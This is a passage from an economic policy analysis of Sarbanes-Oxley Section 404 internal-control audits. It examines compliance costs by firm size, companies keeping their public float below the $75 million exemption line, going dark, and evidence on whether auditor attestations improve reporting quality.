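| Market value | 2003, all companies | 2004, no report on controls | 2004, with a report on controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $75 million | 0.64 | 0.79 | 1.14 |
| $75–250 million | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
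| $250–500 million | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| $500–700 million | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| $700 million–$1 billion | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Over $1 billion | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

Among the smallest companies, those that reported on their controls paid 0.35 percentage points more of their revenue in audit fees than those that didn't. Among the largest, the difference was only 0.06 points. The fees themselves differed more among the largest companies, where they were nearly twice as high for those that reported, compared with 44 percent higher among the smallest. Even in 2003, before Section 404 applied, the smallest companies were already paying about nine times as large a share of their revenue as the largest, since ordinary audits also have fixed costs. Companies with and without reports may also have differed in other ways, so these gaps are only a rough guide to what the rule cost.

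*Was Dodd-Frank justified in granting internal control audit exemption to small firms?* (Mithu Dey and Sullivan, 2012) estimated how much more companies paid for their audits when they first became accelerated filers in 2006 and 2007, and used this premium to predict what exempt companies would pay if they lost their exemption. Relative to assets, the cost was significantly higher for exempt companies and first-time filers than for larger companies. Because first-time filers also pay start-up costs, the method probably overstates what a small company would pay in later years. Mithu Dey and Sullivan did not measure the benefits, and they note that a disproportionate cost could still be worth paying.

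Suppose two companies, one with revenue of $100 million and the other with $2 billion, each pay GAO's median increase of $219,000. The smaller company pays 0.22 percent of its revenue and the larger one 0.011 percent, a twentieth as much. If each earns a profit of five cents per dollar of revenue, the increase takes 4.4 percent of the smaller company's profit and 0.2 percent of the larger one's. In practice, the larger company would have a bigger bill, but even if it paid five times as much, about $1.1 million, it would pay only a quarter of the share of revenue that the smaller company pays.

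Internal costs follow a similar pattern. GAO reports the results of a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti of more than 500 people at companies that comply with the act. Companies with a single location spent about $700,000 on average, and those with ten or more spent about $1.6 million. Companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion averaged $1 million to $1.3 million, while those with more than $10 billion averaged about $1.8 million. A company that spent $1 million on revenue of $1 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue, more than five times the share of a company that spent $1.8 million on revenue of $10 billion. These averages are rough because several people from the same company could answer the survey.

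Section 404 costs rise with a company's size and number of locations, but much more slowly than revenue. Politicians often overstate how fixed the costs are. Representative Wagner, who chaired the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Financial Services' *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (2025), said the costs can exceed $1 million a year and "do not scale", with much the same checklist for a company that makes $50 million as for one that makes $5 billion. The $1 million figure is plausible if it includes internal work, but part of it pays for management's own assessment, which companies must do even when exempt from attestation. Representative Sherman, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, replied that investors lost more than $200 billion at Enron and WorldCom.

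Share prices also suggest that the burden mattered more to small companies. The SEC cites Zhang (2007), who studied the SEC's announcements that it would postpone attestation. The length of a company's delay depended on when its financial year ended. Among companies below the $75 million line, those with longer delays gained 1.3 percent in value relative to the others, or about $286,000 for a company at the group's median market value of $22 million. Among companies above the line, with a median value of $509 million, Zhang found no significant difference.

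The SEC estimates that fewer than 6 percent of exempt companies voluntarily bought an attestation in 2024. For most exempt companies, the attestation apparently costs more than it saves, though they have little reason to consider its value to the wider market when deciding.

The act may also have reduced innovation, which would not show up in compliance bills. Allen, an accounting professor at Brigham Young University, told the House hearing about research with Lewis-Western and Valentine on young companies that invest heavily in research and don't yet generate cash. After the act, these companies spent less on research and produced fewer patents, which other inventors cited less often. Allen suggested that the companies had little cash to spare for compliance and that centralized controls may suit exploratory work badly. Such companies can be large, so a size threshold would not exempt all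 of them. The act came soon after the dot-com crash, which cut funding for many young companies of this kind, so the two effects are difficult to separate.

### Whether costs fell with experience

Regulators expected costs to start falling as early as the second year, once companies had documented their controls and auditors knew where to look. Some early evidence supports this. Gates and Leuschner report that compliance costs declined after the first year. Ebrahim (2010) tracked audit fees from 2000 to 2006 and found that the extra amount smaller covered companies paid jumped in the rule's first years and began to shrink in 2006. Alexander and colleagues also found that costs fell steadily as companies gained experience.

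The four professors, however, found that the gap in costs between companies above and below the $75 million line had not started to close even by the fourth year. Both findings can be true because the survey measured what companies spent, while the professors measured how much more they spent than exempt companies. For example, a covered company's audit fee might fall from $900,000 to $750,000 while an exempt company's fell from $600,000 to $500,000. The covered company would have saved $150,000 but would still be paying 50 percent more than the exempt one.

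Fees also seem to rise less now when a company first comes under the rule. GAO cites Kinney and Shepardson (2011), who found that audit fees rose more than 50 percent in the year companies lost their exemption between 2004 and 2007, against about 8 percent at companies that were already covered. GAO's own figure for 2020 to 2022 is 13 percent. The drop could overstate how much cheaper attestation has become, because the same dollar increase is a smaller percentage for companies that already pay higher fees. The $80,000 increase the year before also suggests that some companies now spread the cost over two years. In GAO's data, the median company's fees rose another $47,000 the following year.

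In 2007, the PCAOB tried to reduce costs by changing the audit. Its Auditing Standard No. 5, which remains in force as AS 2201, replaced the 2004 standard. The new standard removed procedures that the PCAOB considered unnecessary and directed auditors toward the accounts and controls where a serious error was most likely. For example, the auditor of a company with one warehouse and a lot of inventory might test the stock counts thoroughly and do little work on travel expenses. The SEC issued guidance the same year to help management focus its own assessments similarly.

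Mithu Dey and Sullivan concluded that the new standard had not made the audit fully scalable to company size. However, the companies they studied were first covered in 2006 and 2007, so their estimates could reflect little more than the standard's first year.

In the professors' longer series, the difference in audit fees between covered and exempt companies was significantly smaller in 2009 and 2010, and the difference in overhead was no longer statistically significant. Both differences were back to about their early levels from 2011 on.

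The professors favor the explanation that the premiums had fallen because companies and auditors had become less attentive to controls. Regulators had grown worried about this, and from 2010 PCAOB inspectors, who review samples of audit firms' work, looked harder at how auditors tested controls. Auditors then did more work, and the premiums came back. If the professors are right, some of the savings came from auditors doing less than the standard required. The new standard may also have saved money once auditors had learned to use it, but that alone would not explain why the savings ended, since the standard did not change.

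The premium may also have returned because exempt companies stopped preparing for an attestation. Until July 2010, the SEC could still have ended its postponements and required one, so some of these companies may have spent money to get ready. That would have narrowed the gap between exempt and covered companies. Once Congress made the exemption permanent, exempt companies could stop preparing, and the gap would widen again even if covered companies had changed nothing. The timing fits both this explanation and tougher inspections, so the return of the premium doesn't prove that inspections caused it.

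### The dispute between companies and the PCAOB

Companies and auditors largely blame the PCAOB for increases since then. Representatives of auditors and financial executives told GAO that PCAOB inspectors had found more low-level problems and demanded more documentation. A member of one company's audit committee, the part of the board that supervises the audit, said the auditor's hours for testing controls rose from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and audit fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The company had not grown in proportion. If the fees paid only for those hours, the hourly rate rose only from $300 to $375, so most of the increase came from extra work.

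PCAOB officials answered that the standard had not changed since 2007 and that their approach to inspections had been consistent. The written standard did stay the same, but inspectors can affect how auditors apply it. The standard requires auditors to collect enough evidence, and an auditor whose last inspection went badly will probably collect more. The tougher inspections that began in 2010 also cast doubt on the PCAOB's claim of consistency. The extra work may still be useful, since inspectors may have been correcting audits that were too thin.

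Recent data don't show clearly whether costs are still rising. Protiviti's surveys show that internal costs were fairly flat from 2016 to 2023, which the firm attributes to outsourcing and offshoring. GAO reports no significant change in its 98 companies' audit fees between 2019 and 2023, although those fees rose by about a quarter, with nearly all of the increase in 2021. All 98 companies also lost their exemption in those years, so their fees are a poor guide to the trend at companies that had complied for years.

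New technology could raise or lower compliance costs. Companies have bought cloud software and AI tools to automate their control work, and Protiviti expects savings as these systems mature. Financial executives told GAO that auditors must test a new system in the first year a company uses it, which adds to the fee. A company that replaces its systems every two or three years may therefore keep paying first-year costs and get little of the savings expected from experience.

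## How companies stayed out of reach of the audit rule

A company could legally avoid paying for an auditor's attestation by staying private, leaving the stock market or keeping its float under $75 million. It has some influence over its float, which depends on its share price and the number of shares outsiders hold.

### Keeping the float down

Suppose a company has 10 million shares priced at $10, and outsiders hold 7.8 million of them. Its float is $78 million. If it borrows $4 million and buys back 400,000 of the outsiders' shares, its float falls to $74 million. If it instead pays a special dividend of 50 cents a share, cash leaves the company, so the share price should drop to about $9.50 and the float to about $74.1 million. The company could also lower its share price by canceling an expansion that investors were counting on. Because only the price on the last business day of the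 second quarter matters, it could announce bad news just before that day and hold good news until afterward.

Companies seem to have used most of these methods. In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008) compared 806 exempt companies with 485 that were already accelerated filers, all worth $150 million or less, between June 2003 and December 2005. The accelerated filers had little reason to lower their floats, because at the time they could lose that status only if their revenue and float both stayed under $25 million for two years. The exempt companies were smaller, so the two groups would have behaved differently anyway. To allow for this, they sorted companies from 1999 to 2001, before the act, by the same size rule and measured how much the gap between the groups had changed.

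After the act, exempt companies were 8.5 percentage points more likely to have a float under $75 million a year later than this comparison would predict. Those nearest that limit, with floats of at least $45 million, cut their investment by 3.3 percent of total assets relative to smaller exempt companies, or about $2 million a year for a company with $60 million in assets. Relative to the same smaller companies, they also reduced the number of shares held by outsiders by about 4 percent and were more likely to pay out cash through dividends and buybacks.

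Exempt companies also changed their reporting just before the measurement date. The share of bad news in their press releases rose by 29 percentage points in the second quarter, compared with an average of 22 percent across the sample. They were also less likely to report higher earnings for that quarter, and their earnings recovered unusually strongly in the next, which is consistent with managers shifting some profit between the two quarters.

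The evidence is stronger for some of these methods than for others. The result on bad news rests on only 175 company-quarters of press releases, which the researchers classified by headline. Exempt companies made fewer acquisitions, but that result and the one on second-quarter earnings were only marginally significant. Exempt companies did not clearly sell fewer new shares, although that would have been a simple way to keep the float from growing.

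Gao and colleagues could not tell why managers wanted to stay below the threshold. Some may have thought the attestation would cost shareholders more than it was worth. Others may have wanted to keep auditors away from benefits they enjoyed at shareholders' expense, in which case their avoidance would be poor evidence of whether the rule was too expensive.

### Changing what counts as float

The company with 7.8 million outside shares has a cheaper option, which is to classify more of its shareholders as "affiliates", meaning people who control the company. Affiliates' shares do not count toward float. Directors and senior managers are clearly affiliates, but large shareholders are harder to classify. Companies typically count anyone who owns more than 10 percent as an affiliate, and some use a threshold of 5 percent. If the company starts treating a holder of 500,000 shares as an affiliate,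 its float falls from $78 million to $73 million without any spending or change to its business.

Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, describes a 2016 study by Gao that estimated the true float of 716 companies with market values between $75 million and $150 million and compared it with the float they reported. Companies that could expect higher Section 404 costs counted more of their shares as affiliated.

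In May 2026 the SEC proposed replacing the single-day price with an average over the last 10 trading days of the quarter, according to *More Big News* (2026), a summary on a corporate law site. An average would make a brief dip in the share price less useful for avoiding the audit rule. But it would not change how companies count affiliates, and a company could still lower the average by releasing its bad news two weeks earlier.

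### How bunching estimation works

In bunching estimation, researchers use the excess of companies just under $75 million to estimate how far companies went to avoid the rule and, with a further assumption, what the rule cost them.

Dharmapala collected companies' floats from their annual reports for 1993 to 2015, counted the companies in each $1 million step, and drew a smooth curve through the counts between $50 million and $150 million. The curve leaves out $66 million to $83 million, where companies avoiding the rule might distort the counts, and predicts how many companies would fall in that range without the rule.

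From 2003 to 2015, there were 151 more observations between $66 million and $75 million than the 1,121 the curve predicted, where an observation is one company in one year. Dharmapala found no excess before 2003, when crossing the $75 million line had no consequences.

Dharmapala concludes from this excess that companies reduced their floats by up to $1.2 million to stay exempt, which is a modest response. The curve predicted about 125 observations for each $1 million of float, so the 151 extra observations are about as many as it predicted for the first $1.2 million above the line.

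To convert a distance into a cost, the researcher also has to know what it costs a company to shrink its float. A small excess could mean that the rule is cheap or that avoiding it is difficult. In a 2016 version of the study, Dharmapala inferred a net cost of $4 million to $6 million per company, counting all future years. The later version gives no such figure, because nobody can observe what companies spend on managing their floats.

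Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, fill this gap with an outside estimate. They found that companies near the line mostly replaced shares with debt, so they used other researchers' estimate of how much value a company loses by carrying too much debt. In their model, that loss grows with the square of the share of its float that the company gives up. A company that would naturally have a float of $80 million loses very little by dropping to $75 million, while one at $110 million would have to borrow so much that it is better off paying for the audit. For a company somewhere in between, the two choices cost the same, so its cost of avoidance, which the model can calculate, equals its cost of complying.

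To find that company, they compared the distribution of floats in 2003 to 2007 with the one in 1994 to 2002, before the rule. Share prices move too much for companies to stop exactly at $75 million, so they used the running total of companies up to each size, which is less sensitive to where each one ends up. The total runs above its expected level near the line because companies have moved down past it. If A is the area of that bulge and f is the expected number of companies per $1 million of float, then the farthest company to move came from a distance of

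√(2A/f)

above the line. With 10 companies expected per $1 million and a bulge with an area of 2,000, the distance would be $20 million. Ewens and colleagues also adjust for companies that could have gained by moving but didn't.

They estimate that a company with a float of $94.5 million would do equally well by complying with the audit rule or by dropping below $75 million to avoid it. Dropping below $75 million would raise its debt by 10.8 percentage points as a share of its assets and cost it $122,000 a year, so the rule must cost it the same amount. The table applies their formula to companies that differ only in size.

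| Float without the rule | Yearly cost of staying under $75 million | Yearly cost of the rule | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million | $9,500 | $122,000 | Stay under |
| $90 million | $76,000 | $122,000 | Stay under |
| $94.5 million | $122,000 | $122,000 | Either |
| $110 million | $338,000 | $122,000 | Comply |

The $122,000 is a net figure that includes indirect costs, such as managers' lost time, and subtracts gains from better controls, such as cheaper loans. That may be why it is lower than most direct estimates, which count only what companies spend. Companies also have a reason to exaggerate when a regulator asks them what a rule costs.

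### From one company to the whole market

Ewens and colleagues used the same method to estimate costs at two other size thresholds. Companies under $25 million could publish shorter reports until 2008, and newly public companies under $700 million have had several exemptions since 2012, including one from the attestation. The researchers then estimated costs for companies of other sizes. In survey data, a company with twice the float of another spent about 37 percent more on Section 404, so its cost per dollar of float was about 31 percent lower.

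For the median US public company, with a float of $102 million, they estimate that the internal-control rules cost 0.9 percent of annual EBITDA (profit before interest, taxes and the gradual write-down of assets). Control and disclosure rules together cost 2.1 percent. If the company pays that every year forever, the present value of the combined cost is 4.1 percent of the value of its shares.

The 4.1 percent, often cited as the cost of being public, covers more than Section 404. The control rules alone cost the median company $126,000 a year, which by the same arithmetic is worth about 1.8 percent of its float. Even that includes the cost of earlier filing deadlines, which began at the same $75 million line, and of management's own assessment, which smaller companies could also put off until 2007. The journal version, *Regulatory costs of being public* (2024), puts the combined figure at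 4.3 percent, with a range of 2.1 to 6.3 percent depending on how the estimates are extended to other companies.

Dharmapala estimates that companies moved by up to $1.2 million, while Ewens and colleagues estimate up to $19.5 million. Much of the gap probably comes from what each study assumes about companies that did nothing. Dharmapala's figure is calculated as if every company close enough to the line moved. If only one in ten did, the same excess would mean that some came from as far as $12 million away. Ewens and colleagues also used only data from 2003 to 2007, when bunching was strongest.

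They disagree about later years too. Dharmapala found almost no bunching from 2010 to 2015, while Ewens and colleagues still estimated a cost of $156,000 a year at the $75 million line for 2008 to 2018, when companies below the line also had lighter disclosure duties. Cheaper audits probably don't explain Dharmapala's result, since the gap in audit fees between covered and exempt companies was back to about its early level by 2011. The JOBS Act may explain part of it. From 2012, newly public companies no longer needed a float under $75 million to be exempt, so some fast-growing companies had less reason to stay below that line. Companies may also have tired of the effort. Ewens told Columbia Business School that manipulating a float takes time and energy, and that a company whose goal is to grow will eventually cross the threshold.

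### Did companies shrink or just borrow?

Whether avoidance did any wider damage depends on how companies went about it. A company that swaps shares for debt still builds its new warehouse, but if a company instead cancels the warehouse to keep its share price down, the rule also hurts its workers and customers.

Gao and colleagues found real cutbacks, but Ewens and colleagues did not. In the second study, companies just under the line had more debt than those just above it, but about the same investment, research spending, profitability and insider ownership. Both studies found higher payouts to shareholders and more bad news in the second quarter.

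Gao and colleagues compared exempt companies of all sizes with companies that were already accelerated filers, while Ewens and colleagues looked only at companies close to the line, some of which had already crossed it. Those companies are more alike, but there are fewer of them, so a modest cut in investment could go undetected. Ewens and colleagues argue that debt is the more natural tool for staying under the line because a company can adjust it by small amounts, while a factory is hard to build in part. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016) also reports that companies near the line favored debt, and warns that this is probably costly for small firms, which already tend to have more debt and a higher risk of bankruptcy.

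A third study can support either side. Albuquerque and Zhu (2018), in *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?*, followed 455 small companies from 2002 to 2005. They grouped the companies by their 2002 floats because the threshold did not exist yet, so companies could not have adjusted their floats to it. Companies that had to comply increased their investment more than those that didn't. They also got larger bank loans and pledged less collateral, so Albuquerque and Zhu conclude that better disclosure made it easier for these companies to raise money.

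However, the same gap would appear if the exempt companies had held back. The comparison group consists of companies that stayed under $75 million through 2004, and Gao and colleagues suspect these companies of staying small on purpose. The better loan terms suggest that complying did help, but they can't show how much of the gap came from gains at the complying companies and how much from restraint at the exempt ones.

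The finding weakens the claim that Section 404 reduced investment by the companies it covered. Earlier support came largely from comparing US companies with foreign ones. For example, Kang, Liu and Qi (2009), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and Corporate Investment*, estimated that US managers, especially at small firms, demanded higher returns from new projects after 2002, while British managers did not. But Albuquerque and Zhu re-examined another study that used British and Canadian companies for comparison, and found that US investment had begun to fall in 1999, three years before the act.

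Gao and Zhang (2019), in *SOX Section 404 and Corporate Innovation*, used the same $75 million line and found that companies subject to Section 404 produced fewer patents, and that other inventors cited those patents less often. A company could keep its research budget and get less from it, for example if it moved toward safer projects that are easier to document. The two studies still conflict on companies that were short of money, where Gao and Zhang found the largest drop in patents and Albuquerque and Zhu found the largest rise in investment.

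If companies did cut investment to stay exempt, then avoiding the rule cost them more than the extra debt does in Ewens and colleagues' model, so the rule must have cost more than $122,000 a year to make avoidance worthwhile. If they mostly reclassified shareholders or timed their bad news, avoidance was cheaper and the rule probably cost less.

### Companies that never listed

The number of US companies on stock exchanges has fallen from more than 8,000 in the 1990s to about 4,000, and many executives blame regulation. Bunching can't be used to study companies that never listed, because they have no float to measure. Ewens and colleagues instead followed 21,066 firms with venture capital funding from 1992 to 2018, of which 1,957 went public. They estimated the float each firm would have had as a public company in each year and the resulting regulatory cost, then measured how much that cost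 affected its decision whether to go public.

A one-standard-deviation rise in regulatory costs, which is a fairly large difference between companies, lowered the likelihood of listing in a given year by 7 percent. But in a simulation of the years after 2000 without Sarbanes-Oxley, the average likelihood rose only from 0.95 percent to 0.96 percent a year. The difference was small because 82 percent of these companies would have had floats under $75 million when they listed, which would have exempted them from the attestation. Companies might also have considered the costs they would face after outgrowing the exemption, but counting seven years of future costs did not change the result.

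Removing all the measured costs would have raised the likelihood that a company would list to 1.4 percent, which explains 7.4 percent of the decline in that likelihood since before 2000. The number of listings would have been 70.6 a year instead of 50.2, offsetting 22 percent of its drop. The second percentage is larger because there were many more venture-backed companies after 2000, so the number of listings fell less steeply than the likelihood that any one company would list. By both measures, most of the decline has other causes, and Ewens points to the ease with which companies can now raise money privately.

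The JOBS Act seems to have had a larger effect. The model predicts that there would have been about 29 fewer listings a year from 2012 to 2018 without the act. The exemption from the attestation was only one part of the act, which also let companies publish less financial history and sound out investors before listing.

These simulations cover only venture-backed companies, which make up about half of those that go public, and only rules that start at a size threshold. They also treat the exemption as given, so they cannot show how many companies would have stayed private if every listed company had needed an attestation from its first year.

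### Companies that left

A listed company can stop reporting to the SEC in two ways. It can "go private", meaning that a buyer or its own managers acquire the outsiders' shares, or "go dark", meaning that it ends its registration while its shares continue to trade in a less regulated market. Going dark was open to companies with fewer than 300 shareholders of record, or fewer than 500 if they also had under $10 million in assets for three years. A bank or broker that held shares for thousands of customers counted as one shareholder, so companies with many investors could qualify.

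*Why Do Firms Go Dark?* (Leuz, Triantis and Wang, 2008) found that about 480 companies went dark from 1998 to 2004, about 300 of them in 2003 and 2004. Knowledge at Wharton reported 198 in 2003, up from 67 in 2002. The timing of these exits closely followed the passage of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the SEC's decisions to postpone Section 404.

Most of these companies said they wanted to save money, which was plausible for the many that were small and struggling. Yet their shares fell by about 10 percent on average when they announced the decision. Part of the fall could reflect bad news about the business, since a company that gives up on raising money from the public probably doesn't expect to grow. But Leuz and colleagues also found that companies with weak boards and plenty of spare cash were more likely to go dark, and that their shares fell further. Few companies kept publishing even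 information that cost little to publish, such as results on their own websites. Some companies therefore seem to have gone dark partly to escape scrutiny.

Going private did not become more common over the same period. An earlier study by Engel, Hayes and Wang had found an increase, but its count included companies that had gone dark, whose shares continued to trade. *Going-Private Decisions and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, by Kamar, Karaca-Mandic and Talley, found that in the year after the act, small US companies that were taken over became more likely to be bought by private rather than public buyers, relative to similar foreign companies. Larger companies showed little change. This shift in buyers could happen without more companies going private. Ewens and colleagues studied 4,217 public companies from 1995 to 2017 and found that higher regulatory costs did not make them more likely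 to go private.

They suggest that this is because much of the cost is sunk, meaning a company cannot recover it once spent. Suppose the controls required for listing cost $1 million to set up and $300,000 a year to run, and being listed is worth $350,000 a year. At an interest rate of 7 percent, the set-up cost is equivalent to paying $70,000 a year forever. A private company would gain $50,000 a year from listing but lose $70,000, so it stays private. A company that has already listed gains $50,000 a year by staying, and leaving would not recover its $1 million. The same rule can therefore keep a private company from listing without causing a listed one to leave. A firm deciding whether to keep AI controls it has already built would be in the listed company's position.

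Sunk costs also help explain why so many companies went dark in 2003 and 2004. Their median market value was only about $4 million, so the SEC's postponements covered them and most had probably not yet paid to prepare for Section 404. Although they were already public, they could still avoid that set-up cost by going dark.

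## Whether audits and exemptions changed the quality of controls

A company that stays exempt saves the auditor's fee, but its shareholders may lose more than that if an audit would have led it to fix its controls. Researchers can't observe the quality of a company's controls directly, so they look for signs of it, mainly the material weaknesses the company reports, its restatements, and its later earnings and share price.

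### How the measures can mislead

A company reports a material weakness only if the weakness exists, somebody finds it and management discloses it. Suppose 20 out of 100 companies with attestations have a material weakness, and auditors find 16 of them. Another 100 companies are exempt from attestation and have just as many weaknesses, but their managers find only eight. If every weakness found is disclosed, the exempt companies report half as many, although their controls are no better. A firm that keeps no log of its AI system's mistakes would look better than competitors that do for the same reason.

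An audit can also reduce the number of reported weaknesses by leading a company to fix them. Management assesses controls as of the last day of the year, so a company whose auditor finds a weakness in June can repair it by December and not report it. A low number of reported weaknesses may therefore mean that audits led companies to fix problems or that no one checked for them.

Comparing managers' and auditors' conclusions about the same company doesn't help show whether audits changed the quality of controls. Among recent filings that included both assessments, SEC staff found only two disagreements. Managers and auditors learn of any weakness the other finds, so management's report at a covered company already reflects the auditor's work.

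Restatements have a similar flaw, because an audit both prevents errors and uncovers them. Suppose 1,000 companies with attestations publish 40 sets of accounts with serious errors, and another 1,000 without attestations publish 60. If 30 of the faulty sets in each group later come to light, both groups restate at a rate of 3 percent, even though the attestations prevented a third of the errors.

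Some researchers therefore also use accruals, a measure that doesn't depend on anyone catching an error. Accruals are the part of a company's profit that it has not yet received or paid in cash, such as sales on credit. If they are much larger than expected for the company's size and sales, managers may be inflating profit, or the company may have made unusually many sales on credit late in the year.

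### Exempt and covered companies side by side

The table combines yearly averages from the SEC that GAO reported for 2014 to 2016 with newer ones from the SEC's 2026 proposal. The restatement columns include emerging growth companies only in the last row, while the column on ineffective controls includes them in the other rows.

| Filer type | Needs an attestation | Reported ineffective controls, 2021–2024 | Material restatements, 2014–2016 | Material restatements, 2021–2023 |
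|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large accelerated | Yes | 5.2% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Accelerated | Yes | 15.7% | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| Non-accelerated | No | 41.8% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| Emerging growth | No | – | 4.0% | 14.7% |

Exempt companies report far more weaknesses than covered ones, even if their managers miss some. Yet non-accelerated filers restated slightly less often than accelerated filers in the earlier period and only slightly more often in the later one. Emerging growth companies restated most often in both periods. Their average for the later period includes a rate of 31.4 percent for 2021, when many shell companies that had raised money to buy another business had to correct the same technical error. Their rate was 7.9 percent in 2023.

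GAO's sample of 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023 weakly supports the view that exempt companies have worse controls. Of the 56 exempt companies, 41 (73 percent) cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses as causes, compared with 26 of the 44 covered companies (59 percent). If the two groups were alike, a gap this wide would still appear by chance about one time in seven. GAO sampled only companies that had restated, so the result can't show whether the exemption makes a restatement more likely.

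Size and age probably explain much of the difference in reported weaknesses. A very small finance team may be unable to separate duties, whether or not an auditor checks. A company that listed last year may still be building its systems. The SEC notes that smaller, younger and loss-making companies are more likely to have deficient controls.

Companies with little or no revenue, however, have less to misstate, because they have few or no sales to record in the wrong year. The SEC cites Lewis and White (2023), who found that newly public biotechnology companies with the exemption restated less often than companies that had needed an attestation before the JOBS Act. Many exempt companies thus have weak controls but simple accounts, which may be why non-accelerated filers report ineffective controls 2.7 times as often as accelerated filers but restate at a similar rate. Another possible explanation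 is that nobody catches their errors.

Many exempt companies also leave known weaknesses in place. About a quarter of non-accelerated filers reported ineffective controls four years in a row from 2021 to 2024, compared with 4.2 percent of accelerated filers and 0.4 percent of large accelerated filers. A yearly test by an auditor may push a company to fix its controls. But some of these companies may have decided that another finance employee would cost more than the weakness does. Investors who see the weakness disclosed every year can pay less for the shares, which they couldn't do if it were undisclosed.

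### The cost of weaknesses that companies didn't report

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimate that the exemption saved companies $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. They also estimate that companies that misreported their controls had $719 million of lower operating performance, and that these companies' failure to disclose weaknesses delayed a $935 million fall in market value.

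The estimate of fee savings comes from comparing how audit fees had changed since 2003 at exempt companies and at small companies that needed an attestation. The difference averaged $73,165 a year, and multiplying it by the 5,302 exempt cases in the sample gives $388 million.

The other two figures depend on identifying companies that reported effective controls but probably didn't have them. According to the securities-law blog Free Writings, Ge and colleagues concluded that about 9.3 percent of the exempt companies that reported effective controls were in this group, and that an attestation lowers the share to 5.8 percent. They then tracked the suspected misreporters' earnings and share returns.

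The $719 million is the estimated profit these companies lost because they left weaknesses unrepaired. For example, a distributor whose stock records are wrong may keep ordering goods it already has. If management never admits the problem, nobody outside the company will press it to fix the records.

The $935 million comes from share returns. The suspected misreporters' shares later fell, and Ge and colleagues assume that honest disclosure would have caused the fall sooner.

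An auditor's fee uses up skilled work that could have gone to something else, while a delayed fall in a share's price mostly moves money between investors. Suppose a share would sell for $9 if investors knew about a weakness, but trades at $10 for a year because they don't. Someone who buys at $10 loses a dollar when the weakness becomes known, but the seller gained that dollar. Anyone who held the share throughout ends up with $9 either way. The delay still does harm, because a badly run company can raise money too cheaply, and buyers who fear such surprises will pay less for every small company's shares. That harm is hard to measure and probably much smaller than $935 million.

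Adding the $935 million to the $719 million would also be a mistake. Share prices fall partly because investors expect lower profits, so the two figures probably include some of the same loss.

Even comparing $719 million with $388 million may make the exemption look worse than it was. Companies with weak controls often have weak managers and would have earned less in any case. Ge and colleagues also estimate that more than half of the misreporting would have continued with an attestation. Unless the $719 million already excludes those companies, audits would have recovered only about 38 percent of it, or $270 million, which is less than the $388 million in fees.

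The exemption's effect on individual shareholders is clearer. Ge and colleagues note that shareholders of all exempt companies received the fee savings, while only shareholders of the companies that misreported bore the losses. At a rate of 9.3 percent, there were at most about 490 cases of misreporting, so the lost profit averaged at least about $1.5 million per case. Someone who owned shares in every exempt company might have come out roughly even, but someone with most of their savings in one company was taking a risk they couldn't see.

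### Companies near the exemption thresholds

Other researchers have compared companies on either side of a threshold, which avoids having to guess which companies misreported. The accounting professors McCallen, Schmardebeck, Shipman and Whited, who estimated a 50 percent rise in audit fees near the $75 million line, also looked for benefits there. They first tested whether reported weaknesses were informative, meaning that a company that reported one was more likely to restate its accounts later.

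According to a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, exempt companies reported somewhat more weaknesses than covered ones, and their reports were no less informative. The study also found no improvement in covered companies' restatements or abnormal accruals. If covered companies had only minor weaknesses left to report because auditors had made them repair the serious ones, their accounts should also have been more reliable.

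Bhaskar, Schroeder and Shepardson (2019) found lower reporting quality at companies with an auditor's attestation. One possible reason is that auditors who judge a company's controls effective can check fewer of its transactions directly, and so miss errors if that judgment is wrong. GAO cites a study more favorable to audits, Guragi and Hutchinson (2019), which found a stronger link between reported weaknesses and restatements at companies covered by the audit requirement than at exempt ones. This suggests that an auditor's involvement makes the reports more informative.

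The professors' results are good evidence against audits having a large benefit for small companies, because the professors compared companies of similar size. Some companies with something to hide may have deliberately stayed below the exemption threshold, but that would make the exempt group look worse, and the professors found no sign that it was worse.

These studies could still have missed a small benefit. If an attestation stops misreporting at only 3.5 percent of companies, as Ge and colleagues' figures imply, the average for the whole group will barely change. Restatements are also rare. Even a simple comparison would need nearly 14,000 yearly observations in each group to detect reliably that audits cut the yearly rate from 2.5 percent to 2 percent. Dharmapala's counts of companies by float suggest that there were only about 6,000 such observations for companies with floats between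 $75 million and $125 million.

After the SEC exempted companies with revenue under $100 million from attestations in 2020, the same professors studied the effects. *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2019, last revised 2024) compares changes at the newly exempt companies with changes at companies just above the revenue limit. If misstatements had risen by two percentage points in both groups, for example, the estimated effect of the exemption would have been zero.

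Newly exempt companies rarely bought an attestation voluntarily. The professors found no evidence that these companies reported more material weaknesses than the comparison companies, misstated their accounts more often, or had larger abnormal accruals.

This result is direct evidence of what happens when regulators remove an audit requirement, but it may be too early to see much damage. Companies that had attestations until 2020 still had the written procedures and trained staff from those years, and some errors in recent accounts may not have come to light yet. The count of weaknesses also relies on reports from managers who no longer have an auditor testing the controls, so the count could stay flat even if controls got worse. And many low-revenue companies have simple accounts, so the finding may not apply to a manufacturer with $900 million in sales.

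### How often auditors warn investors

Audits may have little measurable effect partly because auditors often miss problems with controls. GAO describes a 2023 study by Radu and Zanella of 106 covered companies, half of which had restated their accounts between 2005 and 2018. Auditors had judged controls ineffective (an adverse opinion) at only 34 percent of the restating companies during the period of unreliable accounts or the year before. The other 66 percent had received favorable opinions, which the auditors revised after the problems became public.

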